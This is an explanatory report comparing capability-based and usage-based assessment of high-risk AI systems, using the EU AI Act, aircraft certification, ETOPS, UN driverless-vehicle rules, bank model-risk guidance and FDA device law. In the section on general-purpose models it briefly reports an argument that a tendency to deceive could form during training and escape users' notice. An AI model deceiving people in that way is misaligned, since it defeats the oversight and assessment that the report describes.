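# Usage-Based and Capability-Based Assessment of High-Risk AI Systems

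## Two things to assess: what a system can do and how it is used

High-risk AI systems are systems whose errors can injure people or unfairly deprive them of something important, such as a job or a loan. A regulator, maker or buyer who wants to know whether such a system is acceptable can assess what it can do and how it is used. Assessing what it can do means giving it tasks under controlled conditions and scoring the results. Assessing its use means examining who works with it, for what purpose, and how things turn out. A system can do well in tests but poorly in use, and occasionally the reverse happens.

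A well-known example is a model sold by Epic, an American maker of patient-record software. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts hospital staff. After hundreds of US hospitals had deployed it, researchers at a large academic centre tested it on patients it had not seen. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to medical AI for clinicians, the model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This means it had a 63% chance of ranking a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, while guessing would give 50%. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

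Those numbers describe the model but not what the doctors and nurses did. Staff on a busy ward who see that many alerts may stop reading them, or may defer to the model when their own judgment would have been right (automation bias). The guide cites the sepsis model as proof that a valid model can still fail in clinical use. This is a slightly odd example, since the model failed validation too, but the general claim holds up. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that an accurate prediction does no good if it arrives too late or repeats what the clinicians already know. A model only modestly better than its rivals may be worth having if it reliably identifies when treatment should change.

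### The terms

**Capability-based assessment** evaluates a system by what it can do in tests, regardless of who uses it or why. **Usage-based assessment** evaluates it by who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting, and by the results of that use.

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from law. The *provider* makes or markets an AI system, and the *deployer* uses it. Here, Epic is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider declares in instructions, contracts and marketing (US device law calls this "intended use"). Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it also includes the specific context and conditions of use, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. *Foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that a provider could reasonably expect, such as a hospital running a model for adults on its children's ward. *Operating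 conditions* are the places, inputs, users and circumstances in which a system is approved to work.

Other terms concern evidence. A *user study* is a controlled experiment that measures how people perform with the system, rather than how the system performs alone. *In-service monitoring* is the systematic collection of data on performance and use after release; the term in EU law is "post-market monitoring". It can detect *drift*, a change in performance after release because the inputs, the users, their practice or the system itself have changed. A count of failures means little without the *exposure*, the amount of use the count covers (hours, miles, patients, queries). Ten missed cases is a much higher failure rate among fifty patients than among fifty thousand.

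A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do many different tasks and has no single intended purpose. Large language models are the usual example, and several of the definitions above are hard to apply to them.

### What triggers a rule, and what the rule asks for

Legislators have to make two separate choices when they write rules for AI systems. They have to decide whether a system falls under a rule because of its intended purpose or because of its capabilities, and whether the rule then requires test results or results from use. The terms "capability-based" and "usage-based" can apply to either choice, though people who argue about AI rules tend to treat them as the names of two camps.

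What a system can do and how it is used are easily confused. Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, criticized regulation for trying to contain what a system can do instead of holding it accountable for what it does. Stoica is a computer scientist at Berkeley and chairs Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, so has some stake in evaluation after release. The essay's main example is the AI Act's regime for high-risk systems, but that regime classifies systems by intended purpose, as Stoica's own description of it acknowledges. Stoica objects to the demand for proof before release, arguing that nobody can certify in advance what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet. That is a serious argument about evidence, but it has no bearing on which systems the regime treats as high-risk. Stoica would also keep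 testing before release as a baseline, so even the disagreement about evidence is narrower than the title suggests.

The EU has a rule for each of the four combinations. According to the European Parliament's October 2026 briefing *AI Act*, the AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. For the most capable models, the details are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary code of practice that gives providers one way to meet binding duties.

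| What brings the system under the rule | Evidence from tests | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended purpose** | AI Act, conformity assessment: before sale, the provider of a high-risk system shows that it meets requirements such as accuracy and robustness | AI Act, post-market monitoring: the provider collects and reviews experience from use, to see whether the system needs correcting |
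| **Capabilities** | Code of practice, Measure 3.2: the provider evaluates the model with benchmarks, adversarial testing and similar methods | Code of practice, Measure 3.5: the provider gathers user feedback, incident reports and usage data after release |

The trigger is often a proxy for what it is meant to measure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the lower row if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which is a measure of an input to capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows how such a proxy can miss a capable model. A 2024 California bill set its threshold at 10^26 operations. That September, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

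According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a statute that named the dangerous capability directly would create a perverse incentive for developers not to look for it. The two choices do interact here, since some companies would rather not have a test result that triggers a rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third kind of trigger, the developer itself, for instance any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They deliberately leave open what the rule should then require, which shows that one can choose a trigger without settling the requirements.

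### From the system alone to the system in service

The table has two columns, but assessments fall along a scale. At one end, evaluators examine the system alone, usually on stored cases. Testing a model on data held back from its training set almost always overstates its performance, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* treats a test on patients and settings new to the model as the minimum for credibility.

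A further step is the silent trial, in which the model runs on live patient data but clinicians do not see its predictions. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of software that reads brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, recommends such a trial before live use to find out how the model handles local equipment and unusable scans. *TRIAGE*, on the assessment of clinical AI, adds that a silent trial can detect drift without influencing care. Because clinicians do not see the predictions, the trial cannot show how they would use them.

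In the middle of the scale, evaluators test the system with users in controlled experiments. The Alzheimer's review proposes comparing clinicians with and without the AI, and recording changed decisions, review time, extra investigations and errors with clinical consequences. At the far end, the system is in ordinary use, and monitoring tracks failures, performance in subgroups, and changes in scanners and patients.

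User studies don't fit neatly under either capability or use. The EU code lists "human uplift studies", which test how much a model helps people accomplish something, under model evaluation, alongside question-and-answer benchmarks. But on a scale from capability to use, they sit well apart from benchmarks because they measure the person as well as the model.

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, instead distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Their white paper promotes their own forum for field testing, but the distinction is useful. Benchmarks yield abstract knowledge of what a model can do in principle, while pilots, audits and incident reports yield contextual knowledge of one setting. Long field studies and monitoring across many sites yield systematic knowledge, which an employer could use to judge whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework. Although an incident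 report comes from real use, it ranks below a multi-site study because its findings may not apply at other sites.

Moving along the scale from stored cases to real use also has drawbacks. In a test on stored cases, the evaluator controls everything and no patient is at risk. If outcomes worsen after a hospital adopts a model, evaluators may not be able to tell from the records alone whether the cause was the model, a new rota or a bad flu season. By then, people have also been exposed to the risk. Tests on stored cases are cheaper too, which probably helps explain why they are used even where one would expect field data. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies, seven of which relied on historical records.

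Medicine has an older pair of terms for part of this distinction. *Efficacy* is a treatment's effect in ideal conditions, with selected patients and attentive staff, while *effectiveness* is its effect in ordinary practice. Both terms describe effects on people, so neither describes a model's accuracy. A sepsis model could be accurate on stored cases but lack efficacy because even well-rested doctors in a trial don't change anyone's treatment in response to it. If the model did help patients in a trial, it could still lack effectiveness because nobody opens the alert on an ordinary night shift.

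Schwartz and Waters liken most current AI evaluation to a clinical trial and call for something closer to epidemiology alongside it. The comparison seems too favorable to benchmarks, because a trial gives the drug to patients, while a benchmark tests the model without any users. Their other comparison, with a clinical laboratory result, is more accurate.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

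The distinction between capability and propensity is separate from the scale. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a *propensity* as what it tends to do. A system may be able to assign staff to tasks for the best output, yet keep giving the responsible jobs to men. That example comes from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which also explains why the two need different mathematics.

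For a capability, more is never worse. The standard model from educational testing gives the probability of success on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. A propensity can be too weak or too strong. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. A timid system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two curves,

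P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the system tends to succeed, and A scales the peak to 1. If U goes to infinity, too much of the tendency never hurts, and the formula turns back into the one for capabilities.

The researchers used prompts to push six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on traits such as risk aversion. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks held out from it, and propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either alone. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers induced the tendencies deliberately and measured them with easy questions so that ability would not interfere. The tests are also still rough. For the larger set of 28 propensities, one language model wrote the test items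 and another judged, without seeing the answer, which range of the trait each item called for. Its judgement matched the intended range exactly on 30.5% of items, and both ends of the range were within one level of the intended ones on 83.2%.

Regulators have begun to distinguish capabilities from propensities. The EU code lists offensive cyber skills and autonomous operation among capabilities, and discriminatory bias and a tendency to "hallucinate" among propensities. Propensity is still different from use, because a propensity measured on a benchmark describes the system alone. It may predict how the system behaves in use better than a capability score does, but it is measured without real users or a setting such as a hospital ward.

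### Models without a purpose

Older assessments of AI relied on knowing what the system was for. Brookings' *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general purpose AI* argues that designers built traditional models largely for a specific context, and that people can foresee harm more easily when they know the context beforehand. The AI Act likewise originally targeted only systems with a specific intended purpose, and legislators added the section on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

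The definitions in the 2024 text still depend on a system's intended purpose. "Performance" means a system's ability to achieve that purpose, foreseeable misuse is use that departs from it, and testing in real-world conditions is testing for it. These definitions cannot be applied to a bare language model, which has no specific intended purpose. One can assess how well a sepsis model performs because its task is known, but for a model that drafts contracts, writes code and discusses symptoms, one must first specify the task, and the list of possible tasks is endless.

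One option is to test for capabilities that would matter whatever the purpose. The EU code does this with a list of fourteen, from weapons-related skills to the control of physical systems. This still involves some usage-based assessment, because someone has to choose the capabilities by imagining how they would be used. The code also calls for evaluations to match the expected context of use, including the tools and surrounding software the model is likely to have.

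The alternative is to wait until a company builds the model into a product with a declared purpose, such as a triage tool, and then assess the product, where the familiar methods work again. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this comes too late for some risks. They argue that a tendency to deceive, for example, would take shape in training, and the product's users could hardly detect it. They also doubt that legislators can foresee which uses would need rules.

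People use AI systems for many purposes that providers never declared. Someone who asks a general assistant about chest pain is using it for triage, regardless of the provider's terms. A test can measure how good the answer is, but assessors need data from actual use to learn how many people ask and what they do next.

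## What the rules for aircraft, automated vehicles and bank models require

Aviation authorities have assessed machines and their use separately for decades. One approval covers an aircraft's design, others cover the airline that flies it, and further duties apply while it is in service. The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles make the manufacturer responsible for nearly all of these tasks, while American bank supervisors leave most of them to the bank when it uses models.

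### Certifying an aircraft's design

The maker of an airliner first needs a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the authority's safety standards. In the United States, section 25.1309 of the aviation regulations sets the criteria for most systems on large airliners. The maker must carry out a system safety assessment. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes this as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that its systems meet safety requirements.

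Engineers list the possible failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, and rate each by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer it must be. The table shows the probability ranges that European certification uses, as given by Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, and adds the severity that goes with each.

| Term | Average probability per flight hour | Worst effect allowed |
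|---|---|---|
| Probable | Above 10^-5 | Minor: slightly more work for the crew |
| Remote | 10^-5 or less, but above 10^-7 | Major: much more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin |
| Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less, but above 10^-9 | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board |
| Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |

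The last row is the well-known target of one in a billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. Suppose that system failures should cause less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, and that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally gives

10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

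So the target applies to each failure condition, and the aircraft as a whole is allowed 100 times as much risk, on the round assumption that it has 100 such conditions. An aircraft with 300 could meet the target for each one and still carry three times the total risk allowed.

No manufacturer can demonstrate a failure rate this low by flying. A thousand aircraft, each in the air 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to measure, and the ways those failures can combine.

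This looks like a pure assessment of capability, but the calculation depends on how airlines will maintain the aircraft. A *latent failure* is one that nobody notices when it happens, such as a backup valve that sticks while the main valve is working. Suppose the main valve fails once in a million hours and the backup once in 100,000 hours, and mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours. At a random moment, about 500 hours have passed since the last check, so the chance that the backup has already failed is roughly 500 in 100,000, or 0.5%. The chance of losing both valves is then

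10^-6 × 0.005 = 5 × 10^-9 per flight hour,

which is five times the target. Checking the backup every 100 hours brings it down to 5 × 10^-10, which passes. The valves are identical in both cases, and only the inspection schedule has changed.

The FAA's 2024 rule is largely about latent failures. The FAA acknowledges that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that could cause a catastrophe in combination with one other failure. Manufacturers now have to limit the likelihood of such combinations. They must also list any inspections that their assessment relies on in the airworthiness limitations, the part of the maintenance instructions that airlines have to follow.

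Accidents and incidents in service prompted the rule, which responds to recommendations that American accident investigators made in 1999, 2002 and 2014. An advisory group proposed consistent criteria in 2010, the European regulator adopted them in 2020, and the FAA's version took effect in September 2024, when the criteria it revised were more than fifty years old. Aviation does use experience from service to revise its design standards, but the slow pace matters to anyone who treats it as a model for AI.

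Type certification also covers how pilots use the aircraft. A companion standard requires equipment that trained pilots can operate safely and that helps them manage their own mistakes, so makers test designs with pilots before any airline flies them. The safety assessment also assumes that pilots will respond to a failure in a certain way, and this assumption can be badly wrong, as it was for the Boeing 737 MAX. The investigators' 2014 recommendation was to better justify assumptions and data sources where a design uses new technology. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on this.

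### Approving the airline and watching the fleet

An airline needs its own approval to carry passengers, even if its aircraft have type certificates. The authority examines the airline's management, maintenance, manuals and training, and its pilots have to qualify on the type of aircraft they fly. In the terms of AI law, the maker is the provider and the airline is the deployer. Each has to satisfy the authority separately, so an airline cannot make up for being badly run by flying good aircraft.

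Once the aircraft is in service, makers and airlines must report certain failures and defects. If a defect could make other aircraft of the same type unsafe, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or restrict them. Directives work partly because each airliner is registered, so the authority knows who has to comply. Airlines also run safety management systems, standing procedures for finding and addressing hazards and checking that the remedy worked.

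The rules for extended operations, known as ETOPS, combine these approvals. A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine over the ocean has to reach an airport on its remaining engine, so the rules limit how far it may fly from a suitable airport, measured in minutes of flight on one engine. A manufacturer can justify a longer limit by showing that engines on that aircraft type have a low rate of in-flight shutdowns across the world's airlines, and longer limits require lower rates.

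A simplified calculation shows why the shutdown rate matters so much. Let r be the rate of shutdowns per engine hour and T the diversion time in hours. One of the two engines shuts down at a rate of 2r per flight hour, and the chance that the other then fails during the diversion is about rT. The rate at which an aircraft loses both is therefore

P = 2r × rT = 2r²T.

With one shutdown per 100,000 engine hours and a three-hour diversion, P is 6 × 10^-10 per flight hour, which is within the one-in-a-billion target. If engines shut down twice as often, P rises to 2.4 × 10^-9, which is not. Because the rate is squared, halving it would justify a diversion four times as long. (These inputs are illustrative, and are not the regulatory thresholds.)

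The formula assumes that the engines fail independently, but contaminated fuel can stop both, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. The airline controls some of these common causes, which is a good reason to require it to get its own ETOPS approval, covering maintenance, flight planning and crew training. If shutdowns later become more frequent, the maker and the airlines have to find out why, and the authority can shorten the limit.

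A new type has no service record, so its maker can use another route, called early ETOPS. The maker must show how the design avoids problems that occurred on earlier engines and aircraft, run the engine through a long series of simulated flights and diversions, and test the whole aircraft in flight. It must also track and resolve any problems that arise, including those in the first period of service. Tests can therefore replace a service record, but the regulator requires far more of them than it otherwise would and continues to monitor the aircraft afterwards.

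ETOPS is probably the best precedent for widening an AI system's operating conditions based on evidence from use. A hospital's triage tool, for example, might start with adults in one department and expand to other departments if it performs well. But ETOPS relies on engine shutdown rates, which are practical to measure because shutdowns are unmistakable, airlines record engine hours, and shutdowns are common enough to count without being disasters in themselves. An equivalent measure for a triage tool is much harder to find, since a wrong answer may go unnoticed for months and nobody may know how many patients the tool has assessed.

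### Fitting machine learning into aviation

Engineers developing conventional aircraft software start with requirements for the aircraft, break these down into requirements for each component, and then check that the code meets them. But much of a machine-learning model's behaviour comes from its training data. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes that developers may be unable to specify such behaviour fully in this way.

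EASA keeps the existing scheme and asks for additional evidence. An applicant states the system's intended function and the boundaries of its operating conditions, which EASA calls the "operational domain". The applicant must then show that its data represent that domain and that the model performs reliably there, including in abnormal and borderline conditions. EASA also suggests that authorities ask how the operator will detect declining performance, drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

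The amount of evidence depends on what people do with the output. EASA sorts applications into four levels by the relationship between system and user:

- **Level 0:** the system gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with an end user and without a link to decisions.
- **Level 1:** it assists a person who decides.
- **Level 2:** it takes decisions or actions itself under human oversight.
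- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The same logic applies to software that aviation companies use internally. EASA says a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If staff rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool does need qualification. Two maintenance firms could therefore face quite different requirements for the same program. This is sensible as long as the checking is real. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

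EASA published its main proposal, the notice NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through changes to the EU's basic aviation law. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) describes the notice as a generic framework aimed at Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the separate branches of aviation. EASA published a proposed third version of its AI guidance in June 2026, but its September paper listed no second proposal. Rules for aircraft systems that act without human supervision, the most demanding case, are the furthest from being settled.

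In the United States, when a design has a feature that the FAA's standards did not foresee, the agency can write *special conditions*, which are rules for that particular design. It did this for newer flight control systems before the 2024 rule brought them under general standards. A learned component could presumably be approved for an American airliner in the same way, one design at a time. The FAA would gain experience before committing to a general standard, but applicants would be unsure what they will have to show. The FAA lists reduced reliance on special conditions as one of the benefits of its 2024 rule.

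### Automated vehicles

A driverless car has no trained crew, and its owner may be a private person with no safety department, so someone else has to do the work that airlines do in aviation. New UN rules give most of that work to the manufacturer. The UN's forum for vehicle regulation approved them on 24 June 2026, and *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

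The forum adopted identical requirements in two separate votes, because countries belong to two partly overlapping agreements. One vote produced UN Regulation No. 185, for countries in which an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It covers vehicles from passenger cars to buses and heavy lorries, as well as some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. The other vote produced a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law and can use with or without approval before sale. All the major car markets backed the rules, including the United States, China and the European Union. An official of the UN body told AFP that the rules should enter into force in January 2027, CTV News reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so as of early December 2026 no manufacturer had yet had to comply with them.

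GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the evidence manufacturers will have to supply: a safety management system; tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads; a safety case; and monitoring and reporting after deployment. The safety management system is subject to audit, so part of the assessment concerns the company rather than the car.

The methods make up for one another's weaknesses. Simulation can cover a huge number of dangerous situations, but its results are only as accurate as the simulator. On a track, testers can repeat a few of those situations with a real vehicle, such as a dummy pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and check whether the simulator predicted what happened. Driving on real roads produces situations that no tester thought of, though most of it will be uneventful. Monitoring after release covers far more driving, including in conditions that have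 changed since the tests, but by then the public is exposed to whatever the tests missed.

The *safety case* brings all this together. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The vehicle does not have to reach any single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative presented the drafts in March 2026 as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on tests with a pass mark.

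Fixed tests alone would not be enough, because manufacturers would learn to pass them and no set could cover everything that happens on a road. But the alternative depends heavily on the assessor's judgment. The standard is that the system "poses no unreasonable risk", and two competent authorities could disagree about whether the same safety case meets it. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target also rests on assumptions, but it gives both sides a specific number to argue about.

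Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, called the regulation "use-case agnostic", which probably means that one set of rules covers robotaxis, buses and lorries. Each manufacturer's evidence must still relate to specific operating conditions, since a system that is safe at 30 km/h in a dry city centre may be dangerous on an icy motorway.

The UN bodies do not regard the work as finished. In May 2026 they were seeking another three years for the group that drafted the rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules as the beginning of a framework but cautioned against treating them as "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

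In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and can then sell them without the government's prior approval. Afterwards, the regulator can test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls. The standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, so a car could meet them without anyone outside the company having judged how well its software drives. The regulator therefore relies much more on evidence from use, including the crash reports that companies must file. American support for the UN text does not by itself change this, because regulators would still have to write its requirements into American rules.

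Self-certification lets manufacturers improve their products quickly, and the government doesn't have to judge technology it may not yet understand. But a recall comes after defective vehicles are on the road. Recalls work best for faults that show up early and can be traced to the vehicle, and less well for a system that is slightly worse than a human driver in rare conditions.

### Bank models

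Banks use statistical models to approve loans, value assets and estimate how much capital they need. From 2011 until April 2026, the main American text on such models was guidance known as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, and the FDIC's version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, gives two main reasons why models cause harm. A model may contain fundamental errors, or people may use it "incorrectly or inappropriately". Even an accurate model can be high-risk if the bank misapplies it.

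Few other regulatory texts address capability and use together so plainly. The guidance also explains that a bank may misuse a model deliberately, by applying it to a new product or market, or unintentionally, because market conditions or customers' behaviour have changed. The second case is drift, which AI researchers usually treat as a problem with the model's performance, but the bank agencies counted it as misuse. If a model was built on salaried borrowers and a bank's new customers are mostly freelancers, the bank is using it outside the conditions it was designed for, even though the model itself has not changed.

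The guidance asked banks to begin by stating the model's purpose clearly, then to test it over a range of inputs, including extreme ones, to find out where it becomes unreliable. People with enough independence, expertise and authority to force changes were then to examine the model critically, which the agencies called "effective challenge". An expert whose bonus depends on the model's approval has an incentive to overlook its flaws, and even an independent expert can't get them fixed if management ignores the findings. Because errors can survive even a rigorous review, the agencies also recommended limiting how a model is used and monitoring its performance.

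In the 2011 text, the agencies wrote that users can spot problems that developers miss, but that they concentrate on whatever affects their own results and are less likely to question an output that favours them. A trader who will complain about a model that undervalues their positions may say nothing about one that overvalues them. Users may also conclude that a model carries little risk because decisions based on it have looked good for the bank. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a model works, and this surely applies outside banking.

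On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced this text with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Orrick writes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that people had been applying the old guidance more prescriptively than the agencies intended. The new text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC's version of the old one had generally exempted only those below $1 billion. Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow the new guidance, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law that result from poor model management.

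The revised guidance assesses both the model itself and its place in the business. *Inherent risk* depends on the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. *Materiality* depends on the model's purpose and on what the agencies call its exposure, which is how much the bank's decisions depend on the output (for instance, the size of the loan portfolio), not how much the model is used. Similar models can therefore carry different risks at different banks. If a model matters little, a bank may do no more than list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it matter.

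To validate a model, reviewers examine whether its design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor it as products, customers and markets change. The first step assesses the model alone, and the other two draw increasingly on its use. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use the model sooner if it pays more attention to the model's limitations and adopts suitable controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that extends a model to a new purpose should consider analyzing that use further.

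The revised text still warns that a sound model can be dangerous if used wrongly, but no longer presents wrong use as one of the two main causes of risk. Its passage on model use still recommends feedback from users, but omits the earlier caution that they tend to overlook errors in their favour. That seems a loss, since the caution was one of the most useful parts of the original.

The revised guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. In its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of these systems "in the near future". They had not yet done so in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA. For several months, then, banks had no guidance written for these systems beyond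 a general reminder to choose appropriate controls for whatever the text did not cover.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework starts from a clearly defined purpose and a list of the actions that a system may take. A bank that uses a general-purpose model therefore has to define the purpose itself. Testing and performance monitoring are separate components, so examiners can look at both kinds of evidence.

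Under the framework, a bank may classify its systems by the potential consequences of failure, how much authority it has given them and how closely people supervise them, instead of by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. In that case, classifying by capability alone would rank the two systems in the wrong order. April's guidance would probably not count the simple agent as a model, because it excludes software that merely follows fixed rules.

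The OCC's framework creates no new duties for banks, and examiners are free to use it or not. To act against a bank that ignores it, the supervisor would have to show that the resulting practice was unsafe or unlawful on other grounds. By contrast, an airline can lose the right to fly a route if it ignores the conditions of its ETOPS approval.

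## What the rules for medical devices require, and what evidence regulators receive

Unlike an airline, an American hospital does not need its own approval from the regulator, in this case the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before it starts using an AI device. The FDA assesses the device and its maker, and leaves most decisions about how the device is used to the hospital and its doctors. American device law therefore relies heavily on a prediction of how people will use a product, and much less on evidence of how they actually use it.

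### Intended use and the routes to market

Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The same language model can therefore be a medical device when it interprets symptoms but not when it drafts appointment letters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded administrative tools, wellness apps, patient records and some software that advises professionals. Advisory software is excluded only if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

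The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and a device's intended use strongly influences its class. Software that measures a lung nodule for a radiologist generally needs less evidence than software that classifies the nodule as harmless, even if both run the same neural network.

Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through a 510(k) notification. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The maker does not usually have to show that patients do better. For example, a company with new software for spotting brain bleeds can show that it does about as well on stored scans as an older product with the same purpose. If the older product never went through a clinical trial, the new one may not need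 one either, and it can then serve as the predicate for a later device.

A device with no predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The first maker has more to prove, because the FDA has to decide what would keep this type of device acceptably safe. The FDA can then set requirements for every later device of the type, including particular tests. Class III devices need premarket approval, a route few AI devices have taken, and the maker must supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

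The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service. For most of them, the agency assessed whether the product was similar enough to an earlier one. It has also considered exempting several types of AI radiology software from premarket notification.

### How people use the device

If a user's mistake could cause serious harm, the FDA generally expects the maker to carry out human-factors validation before selling the device. The maker recruits people like the eventual users and watches them use the finished device, without coaching and in realistic conditions, for the tasks in which an error would be dangerous. Observers note errors and near misses, then ask the participants what went wrong. They might find that some nurses read a risk score of 8 out of 10 as a risk of 8%.

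FDA guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a confusing screen would mislead one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes the mistake is

1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 0.79.

For a screen that would mislead one user in a hundred, the chance of observing the problem falls to about 0.14. The method is good at finding common problems but often misses rare ones. It also tests whether people can operate the device safely, not whether their decisions improve. A session of an hour or two provides little evidence of what the same nurses will do after six months of false alarms.

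Once a device is on sale, doctors may use it *off-label*, meaning for a purpose or type of patient that the FDA did not review. American law deliberately leaves this to medical judgment. A radiologist can therefore run software on children's scans even if the maker tested it only on adults. The maker may not promote the unreviewed use, but the FDA does not treat the device's intended use as changed merely because the maker knows about the off-label use.

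Off-label use is sometimes justified. Children and people with rare diseases would often go without treatment if doctors kept to the label, because manufacturers have little commercial reason to study small groups. But while a surgeon who uses an implant off-label can at least see how it fits, a radiologist who uses an AI model off-label may have no way of telling that it is less accurate on children's chest scans. The evidence that supported clearance covers the declared use, and nobody has a general duty to produce evidence for off-label use.

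### Duties after approval

Makers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they need not report malfunctions.

The FDA can also require a maker to collect and analyse data on a marketed device, under section 522 of the main device law. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, cites this power and proposes adding inspections of AI devices whose outputs have given objective grounds for concern. That would spare most makers the expense, but somebody would first have to notice the inconsistent outputs, which is a large part of what monitoring is for.

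The FDA reviews a device on the assumption that it will stay much the same after sale, and significant changes normally require a new submission. A maker can get certain changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes each modification and how the maker will assess it. For example, a company might plan to retrain its software on images from a new brand of scanner and promise to release the update only if it still finds 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025. They are a sensible way to handle changes that the maker initiates, but they don't address drift that starts in the hospital.

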